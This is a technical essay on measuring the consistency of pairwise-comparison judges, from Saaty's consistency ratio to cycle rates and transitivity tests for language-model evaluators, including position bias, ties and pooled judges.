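Most later thresholds are Saaty's limit converted to other indices. *The geometric consistency index* gives GCI limits that correspond to a CR of 0.1, and explicitly leaves aside whether CR is a valid measure. The limits are 0.315 for three items, 0.353 for four and about 0.37 for more. Çoban (2023), in *Analysis of Consistency Indices of Pairwise Comparison Methods*, did the same for 14 indices, using 30,000 random matrices for sizes from three to ten. These conversions make the indices easier to use side by side, but they don't further justify the limit. They are also difficult for large matrices, because random ones offer almost no examples near the limit. At Vargas's rates, 30,000 random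 six-item matrices would include about three that pass, and with eight or more items there would usually be none.

Missing answers require a real change to the method. Ágoston and Csató fill each gap with the value that makes the matrix as consistent as possible, and then calculate CI. This flatters the judge, so they do the same to random matrices and calculate a new RI. For n items and m missing comparisons, the result is close to

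RI(n, m) ≈ [1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2))] × RI(n, 0)

The bracketed term is the share of redundant comparisons that remain. With six items and four missing comparisons, it is 0.6, which gives an RI of 0.749, compared with 0.758 in their simulation.

They apply this to one of the Budapest students, who was comparing six summer houses. With the ordinary RI, CR stays below 0.1 throughout. With the corrected RI, it jumps at the seventh answer, when the student rates the second house at 7 times the fourth. They suggest that the student reconsider this answer. The student's earlier answers, multiplied along a chain through the other houses, imply a ratio of 31.5. But the scale stops at 9, so even the highest answer would have left a large gap.

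### Statistical tests

A statistical test could replace the fixed limit with one that allows for chance. Vargas proposes testing whether a judge's CI is significantly above a tenth of RI, assuming that the judge's CI varies like a random matrix's CI scaled down to a tenth. Based on the percentiles, the test at the 5 percent level rejects a matrix only if its CR is above 0.42 for three items, 0.24 for four, or 0.13 for eight. The test sets a higher limit for small matrices because they give little evidence, whereas Saaty lowered the limit to 0.05 for three items because a small matrix should be easier to get right.

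Vargas concludes that 10 percent is "just right" and compares it to the choice of a significance level, but the comparison is weak. A significance level is the chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable judge, whereas the 10 percent threshold defines which judges are acceptable, and the test assumes that definition.

*Dynamic Thresholds of Geometric Consistency Index Associated with Pairwise Comparison Matrix* (Lin, Kou and colleagues, 2022) follows up tests that Lin, Kou and Ergu published in 2013 and 2014. It assumes that the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed in log units, so the sum of their squares, divided by the error variance, follows a chi-square distribution. The limit for the GCI then depends on the number of items, the significance level and the error variance. The variance is unknown, so the paper sets it to 2k × RI, where k runs from 0 for a perfectly consistent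 judge to 1 for a random one. The analyst chooses k based on the judge's expertise and experience.

Unlike a fixed limit, this at least makes the assumption visible. But doubling k doubles the limit, so whether the judge passes depends on how good the analyst already thought it was. The independence assumption also fails for the errors the test uses, because the fitted weights make those errors depend on one another.

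### Garuti's defence of the index

Critics often attack Saaty's limit by pointing to a single bad answer that it lets through. For example, a judge compares three bars of equal length and says that the first is twice as long as the third. The other two answers are correct, and CR is 0.05. Garuti replies that the error should be measured in the weights, because those are what a decision-maker uses. Here the weights are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26 instead of a third each. By Garuti's own similarity measure, the two sets of weights are 86 percent similar, just above the 85 percent that Garuti considers acceptable.

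The redundant comparisons limit the damage, especially in larger matrices. With six equal items and one ratio of 5 that should be 1, the similarity is 87 percent. This is a good answer to critics who judge a matrix by its worst entry, but a less convincing defence of the limit, because the 85 percent line is another convention and the first bar in the three-bar case still gets 59 percent more weight than an equally long one. Garuti, who calls the index "just a thermometer not a goal", concedes that 10 percent may be too lax and suggests 5 percent for three items and no more than 6 or 7 percent for larger matrices.

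### Judges that only name a winner

Most language-model judges name a winner and give no ratio, so CR is undefined until somebody decides what number a win is worth. That choice can determine whether the judge passes. Suppose a judge ranks three responses without contradicting itself. If the overseer records every win as a ratio of 2, CR is 0.05 and the judge passes. If every win counts as 3, CR is 0.13 and the same verdicts fail. If every win counts as 1.1, even verdicts that form a loop pass.

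An overseer could obtain ratios by asking the judge each question many times and dividing wins by losses. A response that wins nine times out of ten would get a ratio of 9. These ratios would measure how reliably the judge prefers one response rather than how much better that response is. They would also need their own RI, because they are not limited to the 17 values on Saaty's scale.

Saaty's 2001 paper requires near consistency for judgments but accepts much less of it for the results of games, which do not depend on anybody's judgment. An AI judge's verdicts are recorded as wins and losses, like game results, but they are still judgments, so this distinction gives an overseer no threshold either.

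The nearest equivalent to Saaty's rule would limit the cycle rate to a tenth of what chance produces. If a judge decided every comparison by coin flip, a quarter of all triples would form cycles on average, so the limit would be 2.5 percent. The average rates that Gupta and Kumar measured for coherence, from 0.8 to 4.1 percent, fall on both sides of it. But the argument for a tenth is as weak here as it is for Saaty's rule, and this limit would lack even the decades of use that have made Saaty's familiar.

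A cut-off can carry over from one setting to another only if a given cycle rate means much the same in both. That is doubtful, because the students' inconsistency depended so much on the task. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts broke transitivity about twice as often when the competing models were close in ability. A good judge facing hard comparisons could therefore fail a cut-off set on easy ones. The two settings would also need similar tournament sizes and the same treatment of ties.

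A threshold also has to suit its purpose. People use Saaty's limit to decide whether to reconsider a few answers before making one decision. An overseer usually wants to know whether to rely on a judge for thousands of verdicts, so the useful limit is the cycle rate at which the judge starts making too many mistakes. To find that rate, the overseer needs reference verdicts from the same kind of task, which show how accuracy changes with the cycle rate. Anyone who proposes a cut-off for AI judges should be able to show that evidence. If the cut-off is based only on a comparison with coin flips, passing it shows only that the judge is more consistent than random choice.

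## What cycle rate would chance, noise and sample size produce?

A judge that flips a coin for every pair is the natural baseline for a cycle rate. Three items form three pairs, so there are eight equally likely sets of verdicts, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. On average, a quarter of this judge's triples are therefore cycles, however many items it compares.

The coefficient ζ has no such fixed baseline, because it divides the number of loops by a maximum that depends on n. When every choice is a coin flip, its mean is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. That gives 0.5 for five items, 0.375 for six and about 0.09 for thirty. A ζ of 0.4 is therefore slightly below the coin-flip mean for five items but well above it for thirty.

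A judge who flips a coin for each pair can also get a perfect consistency score. For n items, there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) equally likely sets of pairwise choices, and n! of them have no loops, one for each possible ranking. The chance of having no loops is therefore n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). For four items, this is 24/64, or 37.5 percent.

| Items | Mean ζ from coin flips | Largest possible r | Chance of no loops | Most loops that pass the test at 5% |
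|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37.5% | cannot pass |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.7% | cannot pass |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 2.2% | 1 of 20 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.24% | 3 of 35 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.015% | 7 of 56 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.0005% | 13 of 84 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.28 | practically zero | about 966 of 4,060 |

### The test against randomness

The last column comes from a significance test that Kendall and Babington Smith proposed in 1940. The tester counts the loops and works out how often coin flips would produce that few or fewer. If the answer is below 5 percent, the judge passes. Iida lists the limits for up to nine items, and the figure for thirty is an approximation. With five items or fewer nobody can pass, since even a perfect score is too likely by chance. (One loop among six items has a probability of 5.1 percent, which Iida accepts as close enough.)

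R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for software that runs the test, includes an example from the 1940 paper in which a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. The dog preferred apple to meat, meat to the other four foods, and those four to apple. Its choices contain five loops, so ζ is 0.375. The example code labels this "moderate consistency", but coin flips would also produce an average of five loops for six items, and would produce five or fewer 51 percent of the time.

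With many items the test is easy to pass. Coin flips average 1,015 loops among thirty items, and a judge with about 966 passes. A judge that gets 30 percent of pairs wrong at random will pass almost every time. Passing also doesn't show that the judge is measuring quality, since a judge that always picks the longer answer has no loops.

The conclusion also depends on what the tester assumes. According to Iida, sensory testers assume that the samples have a true order, and they use the test to check the taster. In Saaty's method, the analyst assumes that the decision-maker is competent and uses the same test to check whether the items have an order. An overseer who can't assume either one can't tell whether a failed test is evidence against the judge's competence or against the items having an order.

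A judge that guesses on only some pairs can also have the same average cycle rate as one that guesses on every pair, 25 percent. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a rock-paper-scissors model that assigns items at random to three groups. Each group always beats one of the other two and always loses to the other, and only verdicts within a group are coin flips. The average cycle rate is 25 percent because two ninths of triples have one item from each group and always form a loop, as do a quarter of the triples within a single group.

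### The same error rate on every pair

Real judges fall between perfect consistency and random choice. The simplest model assumes that the items have one true order and that the judge gets each pair wrong with the same probability e, independently of the other pairs.

Take three items whose true order is first, second, third. A loop can form in two ways. Either only the verdict between first and third is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or that verdict is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). Adding them gives

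r = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The number of items does not appear in the formula. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya derive the same rate and call this the Condorcet model.

| Error rate e | Cycle rate r | ζ, ten items | ζ, thirty items | Standard deviation of r, thirty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
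| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

The cycle rate separates good judges from mediocre ones much better than it separates bad judges from guessers. It rises by 7 percentage points when the error rate goes from 0.1 to 0.2, but by only 1 point when the error rate goes from 0.4 to 0.5. A judge with an error rate of 0.4 has a cycle rate of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for guessing. With thirty items, this difference is about as large as the chance variation in the cycle rate, so one tournament of 435 verdicts isn't enough to distinguish the two reliably.

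Solving the formula for e turns a cycle rate into an estimate of accuracy:

accuracy = (1 + √(1 − 4r))/2

A cycle rate of 16 percent implies an accuracy of 80 percent. The average rates that Gupta and Kumar measured for coherence, 0.8 to 4.1 percent, imply accuracies of 99 to 96 percent. Accuracy that high would be surprising on something as subjective as coherence, and it is more likely that the model's assumptions are wrong.

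There are five of them:

- The items have one true order, and the judge's verdicts scatter around that order and not around some other one, such as order of length.
- Every pair is equally hard.
- Errors on different pairs are independent.
- The judge is right more than half the time. Error rates of e and 1 − e give the same r, so a judge that gets every pair backwards has no loops either.
- Every pair has exactly one winner.

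An overseer can partly check the second assumption without reference verdicts. If all pairs are equally hard, each pair appears in the same number of loops on average. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya prove the converse for their class of models, in which the items are random draws from a population. Within that class, only the equal-error model spreads loops evenly over all pairs. If loops cluster around certain pairs more than chance would explain, the accuracy formula does not apply.

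### When close items are harder to compare

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge makes more mistakes when two items are close in strength. Three items with worths u, v and w form a loop with probability

2uvw/((u + v)(v + w)(u + w))

The chance that three responses form a cycle is 25 percent when their worths are equal. It falls to 18 percent for worths of 4, 2 and 1, and to 1.6 percent for worths of 100, 10 and 1. The same judge can therefore have a high cycle rate on one set of responses and a low one on another. An overseer who tracks a judge over time may see the cycle rate rise just because the responses have become closer in quality.

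The accuracy formula also gives the wrong answer here. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya work out the case of a Bradley-Terry judge whose items have worths spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a large tournament ζ is about 0.33, so r is about 0.167, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 79 percent. But this judge picks the better item only 69 percent of the time. The formula overestimates accuracy because mistakes between close items cause few loops. In an otherwise perfect order, a mistake between two neighbours creates no loops, while a mistake between the first and last items creates a loop with every item in between.

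The effect of tournament size on the cycle rate r depends on the new items' strengths. Pokharel and colleagues studied items that are each weaker than the one before by a fixed step β, so new items extend the range of strengths. They proved that the expected number of loops then grows in proportion to n. The number of triples grows like n³, so r falls like 1/n².

The proof considers three items separated by a and b positions. Let q_d be the chance that the weaker of two items d positions apart wins. A loop needs either one upset between the outer two items or an upset in both of the closer pairs, so its probability is

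(1 − q_a)(1 − q_b)q_(a+b) + q_a q_b(1 − q_(a+b))

Since q_d is at most e^(−βd), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, the whole expression is less than 2e^(−β(a+b)). Triples that span many positions therefore add almost nothing to the expected number of loops. There are fewer than n triples for any given a and b, so summing over all spacings gives an upper limit proportional to n. The expected number also has a lower limit proportional to n, because each of the n − 2 triples of consecutive items has the same positive chance of forming a loop.

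With β = 0.3, a value that Pokharel and colleagues use in a simulation, the judge gets neighbouring items wrong 43 percent of the time, however many items there are. But the expected cycle rate falls from about 15 percent with ten items to 3.9 percent with thirty and 0.4 percent with a hundred, because a larger share of the triples in a large tournament are easy to judge.

If new items instead come at random from the same population as the old ones, they fill in the existing range, and the expected r does not change with n. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show this for a broad class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. Adding more answers sampled from the same model is close to this case, while adding much weaker models to a leaderboard is closer to the equally spaced case.

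Pokharel and colleagues had three small language models judge sets of 325 to 698 real households or patients. Average ζ was between 0.79 and 0.93, which means cycle rates of about 2 to 5 percent. When they recalculated r on random subsets of 10 to 77.5 percent of the cases, it stayed roughly constant. They concluded that the models' errors do not depend on how close two cases are in the way Bradley-Terry assumes.

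The constant rate is weak evidence for that conclusion because the smaller sets were random subsets of the same comparisons. A random subset has the same expected share of loops as the full set, whatever process produced the verdicts, so verdicts from the equally spaced Bradley-Terry model would also have shown a constant rate. A better test would vary the spread of the items, for example by comparing r among patients of similar urgency with r among patients across the whole range of urgency.

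### Why thousands of triples are not thousands of observations

Thirty items give 4,060 triples but only 435 pairwise verdicts. Each verdict belongs to 28 triples, so one mistake can create many cycles.

For coin flips this overlap does not affect the variance. Knowing one verdict tells you nothing about whether a triple is circular, so any two triples are uncorrelated. For a judge with a constant error rate, the overlap adds a second term. If N₃ is the number of triples and N₄ the number of groups of four items,

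variance of T = N₃ r(1 − r) + 2N₄ r(1 − 4r)

The first term is what independent triples would give. The second comes from triples that share their outer pair and is zero when r is 0.25. With thirty items and 80 percent accuracy, the standard deviation of r is 0.015, about 2.6 times what an overseer would calculate by treating the triples as independent.

For the same judge with ten items, the standard deviation of r is 0.053, so an observed r would usually fall between about 0.06 and 0.26. The accuracy formula converts that range into accuracies from 94 percent down to guessing. With thirty items, the accuracy range narrows to about 75 to 84 percent, if the assumptions hold.

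Chatterjee and Bhattacharya find that when some items take part in more loops than others, the random error in r falls only like 1/√n, where n is the number of items, because the tournament contains a limited sample of items from the population. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many items and about sixteen times as many comparisons. The error falls like 1/n if every item takes part in equally many loops on average, and faster still for coin flips.

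They also offer a method for calculating confidence intervals for ζ, which starts by testing which of these cases applies. They warn that with finite samples these preliminary tests can indicate the wrong case and make the interval too narrow. In simulations of four kinds of judge, 93% to 98% of the intervals contained the true value, against a target of 95%. But each simulated tournament had 1,000 items, which requires 499,500 comparisons.

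Most AI evaluations instead run a small tournament on each of many prompts. An overseer can then treat each prompt's cycle rate as one observation and calculate an ordinary standard error across prompts. This avoids the problem of overlapping triples, as long as the prompts are a fair sample. It also reveals odd prompts. Gupta and Kumar's worst document had 17 loops, more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average.

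### Incomplete tournaments

An overseer who compares only a random selection of pairs can still estimate ζ from the triples in which all three pairs were compared. Pokharel and colleagues tested this on simulated tournaments of thirty items with a true ζ of 0.859. They selected between 20 and 100 percent of the pairs and drew 100 samples at each level. The average estimate stayed close to the true value at every level, but individual estimates varied more when fewer pairs were selected.

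With only 20 percent of pairs compared, or about 87 comparisons, the estimate is too noisy to be useful. Only about 32 of the 4,060 triples are complete, and at this judge's cycle rate just one of them would be a loop on average. One loop more or less changes the estimate of ζ by 0.11. The same number of comparisons would be enough for a full tournament of thirteen randomly chosen items, which takes 78 comparisons and gives 286 complete triples, but the result would depend heavily on which thirteen items the overseer drew.

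The estimate is unbiased only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the verdicts. Some ranking methods save comparisons by concentrating on items that seem close. Close items form more cycles, so the cycle rate among those triples would overestimate the rate for the whole set.

### What ties do to the baseline

If a judge can declare ties, the rate of contradictory triples expected by chance depends on how often random answers are ties. Iida points out that the chance of a tie is 1/17 if the judge picks at random from all 17 values on Saaty's scale, 1/9 if the scale has only odd numbers and their reciprocals, and 1/3 if win, loss and tie are equally likely. Under the definition of contradictory triples that Kułakowski uses, which includes the two patterns with ties, random answers would make about 30, 34 or 52 percent of triples contradictory, respectively.

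The problem is worse when a developer asks about each pair in both orders and records a tie if the answers disagree. A coin-flipping judge then ties on half of all pairs. Only one triple in eight has a winner in all three pairs, and a quarter of those triples are loops. If the developer counts only strict loops but divides by all triples, guessing gives a cycle rate of 3.1 percent, low enough to make the judge look good. Under Kułakowski's definition, 59 percent of triples from the same guesses are contradictory.

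A developer who reports only strict loops should divide the count by the number of triples in which every pair has a winner, and also report the share of ties. For the coin-flipping judge, this brings the rate back to 25 percent. Breaking ties at random gives every pair a winner, but it adds loops that the judge did not produce.

### Checking a published rate against the ceiling

Readers can quickly check published figures against the largest possible r for each tournament size, which is in the first table. At most 8 of the 20 triples in a six-item tournament can be loops, so r can't be above 0.40, either for one tournament or for an average over many.

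*Who can we trust?* uses the Topical-Chat dataset, which has 60 dialogues with six candidate responses each. For engagingness, one of the four criteria, the paper reports an average cycle rate of 0.44 across all its judges. Even judges who were as inconsistent as possible on every dialogue could not reach that rate if they picked one winner per pair.

One possible explanation is that position effects led to double-counting. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and the paper's formula counts one response as beating another whenever the judge gives it a probability above 0.5. If a judge favours whichever response comes first, each response can be counted as beating the other. The formula also counts loops in both directions, so three responses that all beat one another would count as two loops.

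The paper describes averaging the two orders, which would prevent double-counting, but only as preparation for fitting Bradley-Terry models. If the loop count also used the averaged probabilities, the 0.44 must have another cause.

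## What does a cycle prove, and what causes cycles?

Suppose three responses have one true order, A, B, C, and a judge's verdicts on them form a loop. The judge made at least one mistake, because correct verdicts would fit the true order. It made no more than two, because three wrong verdicts would give the reverse order, C, B, A, which contains no loop. The loop does not show which verdicts are wrong. If a judge gets 20 percent of pairs wrong at random, about 40 percent of the verdicts inside its loops are wrong.

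If the responses have no single true order, a judge can produce a cycle without making a mistake. The judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness, with a good reason each time. The cycle is still a problem for a reward model, whose scores cannot reproduce it.

### How many mistakes the loops imply

When a true order exists, the overseer can calculate the fewest mistakes the judge could have made. This minimum is the smallest number of verdicts that must be reversed to remove every loop, because correcting all the mistakes would leave the true order, which has no loops.

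The number of loops is a poor guide to this minimum. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with 102 items in which a single mistake produces either one loop or 100, depending on which two items it affects.

The number of loops, T, and the number of items, n, are enough to calculate a lower limit on the judge's mistakes. Each verdict belongs to n − 2 triples, so reversing it removes at most n − 2 loops, and the judge must have made at least T/(n − 2) mistakes. Mikhailov and Siraj's five-item matrix has four loops, so at least two verdicts are wrong (4/3, rounded up), which matches the minimum they found. If coherence has one true order, the 17 loops in Gupta and Kumar's worst document mean that at least three of the 28 verdicts were wrong.

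The true number of mistakes is usually much higher than the minimum the formula gives. With thirty items, a judge that gets 20 percent of pairs wrong at random makes about 87 mistakes, which create about 650 loops, but the formula's minimum is only 24 mistakes. Searching for the exact minimum would give a higher figure, but it would still miss mistakes that create no loops. The minimum can therefore be evidence against a judge, if it is high, but not evidence in its favour.

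### Five causes and their checks

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on close items | Repeat the same query | Verdicts vary, and loops disappear when the majority decides |
| Preference for a position | Swap the order | The winner changes more often than when the same order is repeated |
| Ties and coarse scores | Use finer scores or probabilities | Contradictions disappear along with the ties |
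| Pooled judges | Separate them | Each judge is free of loops alone |
| Criteria that shift from pair to pair | Ask about one criterion at a time | Each criterion gives an order without loops |

Several causes can act at once, so one positive check does not rule out the others.

### Random noise

Repeating a query a few times is rarely enough to remove cycles caused by noise. If a judge is right 60 percent of the time on every pair, its cycle rate is 24 percent. Taking the majority of nine answers lowers the rate only to about 20 percent, and a majority of 101 lowers it to about 2 percent. Repeats are uninformative at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model give its most likely answer nearly every time. In that case, the overseer can read the model's probability for each verdict or reword the question.

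A cycle that persists over many repeats is not random noise. Pokharel and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that produces the same cycles on every run and therefore always gives the same ranking.

Some language models seem to have stable contradictory preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 items on each of four tasks. They asked about every pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete.

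They then tested whether any single set of scores plus independent noise could explain the choices. If so, when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For nearly every model and task, the choices broke this rule more than noise would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. But the rule is much stricter than transitivity. If A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 90 percent of the time, and A beats C 80 percent of the time, the rule is broken but there is no loop. The result therefore shows structured inconsistency, but it doesn't show that loops are common.

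### Preference for a position

Swapping the order of the two responses can separate position bias from noise. If a judge picks A with probability p whichever response comes first, its winner changes after a swap with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, its winner changes with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50 percent.

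*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that swapping the order of the responses changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs, too many for noise alone. The worst judge, a Gemma model, picked the first response about 88 percent of the time, according to the position-bias model. The Llama and Qwen judges changed their pick in fewer than 50 percent of pairs, so their instability could be noise or mild position bias. Repeating queries with the responses in the same order would help distinguish the two.

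Xu and colleagues examined how position bias and the similarity of the competing models affect transitivity, using answers from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. For each pair of answers, they queried the judge twice in each order and averaged the probability it gave to each answer. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted both strict loops and contradictions that involve ties.

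Most of the contradictions in their headline figures, which are the ones quoted in the first section, depend on ties. The table gives the percentage of instructions with a contradiction for four trios of models, listed from best to worst within each trio:

| Gaps between neighbouring models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
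| Both large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, then small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, then large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Both small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Each row covers only one trio, but GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate among close models also appeared across all 1,140 possible trios of the 20 models.

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo only when ties count. On more than 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner of at least one of its comparisons. Averaging its probabilities over the two orders pushed them towards 0.5, which created many ties. Without ties, its judgments formed a cycle on at most 2 percent of instructions, compared with 25 percent for coin flips. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided these close cases and produced a consistent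 ranking.

They also measured inconsistency without a cut-off. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the third win probability in a triple from the other two. Their soft non-transitivity deviation is the average difference between the observed and predicted probabilities, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The deviation was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the older GPT-3.5-Turbo is clearly less consistent by this measure, with or without ties.

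For the trio of close models, swapping the order of the answers never changed GPT-4-Turbo's winner on 217 instructions. Only one of those instructions produced a contradiction (0.5 percent), compared with 67 of the other 588 (11.4 percent). Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, and that the judge's own criteria can also be intransitive. One case is weak evidence for intransitive criteria. The difference between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of position bias either, because swaps change the winner most often when answers are close, and noise also causes more cycles among close answers.

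Changing the prompt gave mixed results for the same trio. When the judge reasoned step by step first, swapping the response order left the winner unchanged on 301 instructions instead of 217, but contradictions rose from 68 to 153. A checklist of criteria reduced contradictions only from 68 to 64. Averaging the results from both orders worked better, producing 17 to 44 percent fewer contradictions than a single random order.

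### What happened to the AlpacaEval rankings

To measure how much the rankings depend on the baseline model, Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20 percent of models had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61 percent of models had the same position in any two rankings.

The researchers found no strict loops between whole models when they averaged over all instructions and both orders, so such loops did not cause this. The win rates were still inconsistent in size. GPT-4-Turbo won half its comparisons with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent. Small mismatches like this can reorder a leaderboard when several models have similar scores.

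Their remedy was to run a round-robin tournament between the models and fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the results. After adjustment for answer length, the ranking's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent, and its Kendall correlation rose from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. The tournament prevents any single opponent from determining the ranking, although the judge's contradictions remain. It also uses far more comparisons, so some of the gain may come from the additional data. To reduce the number of comparisons, the researchers designed a version that matches each new model with only about log₂ M opponents on a leaderboard of M models, mainly those of similar strength. It performed almost as well.

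### Ties and coarse scores

A judge can produce contradictions involving ties even if it never ranks a worse response above a better one. Suppose A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, but both differences are too small for the judge to notice, so it declares two ties. The difference between A and C is large enough to notice, so the judge picks A, which contradicts the ties.

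Wang and colleagues found that most of the contradictions in their data came from ties. Their questions came from two benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard, and the answers came from models of widely varying ability. The baseline method records a tie when the judge's verdicts differ between the two answer orders. TrustJudge instead adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie over both orders, and picks the outcome with the highest total. A second version keeps the verdict from whichever order has lower perplexity, meaning that the text is more predictable to the model.

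The table gives the results for the first version. "Exact match" is the percentage of verdicts that agree with the human-checked reference verdicts.

| Judge | Groups of four with a contradiction | Groups of five with a contradiction | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
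| GPT-4o | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Contradictions drop sharply for every judge, which supports the view that ties are a main cause. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. Exact match counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference label is a win for one side, so even breaking ties at random would raise accuracy. A fairer test would compare TrustJudge with a baseline that breaks its ties this way.

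Coarse scores cause a related conflict, in which a judge gives two responses the same score but prefers one of them in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues reduced these conflicts by using a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. On a 5-point scale, for example, a response with a 62 percent chance of scoring 3 and a 38 percent chance of scoring 4 would get 3.38 instead of 3. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the full method cut conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3 to 14.9 percent.

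### Pooled judges

A panel can produce a loop even if each of its members has a perfectly consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. Suppose three judges rank three responses as follows:

- Judge 1: A, B, C
- Judge 2: B, C, A
- Judge 3: C, A, B

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each result has a two-to-one majority, so the panel's verdicts form a cycle. Each judge's own preferences are consistent, and the cycle arises because the judges disagree about the order.

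If each judge's comparison matrix is consistent, the geometric mean of their ratios gives a consistent group matrix, so pooling ratios this way cannot create a cycle. But Brunelli warns that a consistent group matrix can also come from very inconsistent judges.

Two judges are enough to show this. The first rates A at twice B and B at twice C, but A at half of C, which is a loop. The second rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but A at 8 times C. Both have a CR of 0.48, far above Saaty's limit. The geometric means of their ratios are √2, √2 and 2, and since √2 × √2 = 2, the group matrix is perfectly consistent. An overseer who calculates CR only for the group would miss both judges' contradictions.

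### Criteria that shift from pair to pair

A judge who scores each response on several criteria and always adds the scores with the same weights cannot produce a cycle. A cycle can appear only if the weights change from one pair to the next.

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky designed a test for this using five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 1/24 in probability and 25 cents in prize. He expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbours and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, produces cycles. Eight students chose one gamble from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. Tversky took each student's majority choice in a pair as their preference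 and concluded that some students had intransitive preferences.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 language models on Tversky's gambles and similar ones. Of the 6,000 triples, 222 formed loops in the direction Tversky predicted and 108 in the opposite direction. Fourteen models leaned towards the predicted direction and five the other way, though one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222. Some models may therefore shift criteria as Tversky expected people to, but most triples formed no loop.

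When Song and colleagues gave twelve models a record of their last ten choices before each new question, the models' majority preferences were less often transitive. The average number of combinations of gambles and wording with fully transitive majority preferences fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. An overseer who wants to measure a judge's own consistency should therefore ask about each pair in a fresh conversation.

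Asking about one criterion at a time may not remove the contradictions. Wang and colleagues had three models judge factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately on 120 questions. On average, 17 to 20 percent of triples contained a contradiction with the baseline method, and 5 to 8 percent did with TrustJudge. The experiment had no overall verdicts on the same questions for comparison, so we can't tell whether separating the criteria helped. But since contradictions remained when the criteria were separated, mixed criteria were not the only cause.

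### One judge with several orders

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Tversky's loops, and many reported since, do not prove that anybody had intransitive preferences. They imagine an adviser who always meets a student at whichever of two offered places is closer. The possible places are an alumni centre, a library and a coffee shop. The adviser teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, and the order of the places by distance is different from each building. Two thirds of the time, the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, and does the same for the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. This is Condorcet's loop with days in place of voters, and the adviser's preferences are consistent on any given day.

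Repeated choices make it possible to test for this. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a loop. If a judge switches between rankings, the average therefore cannot exceed two either:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

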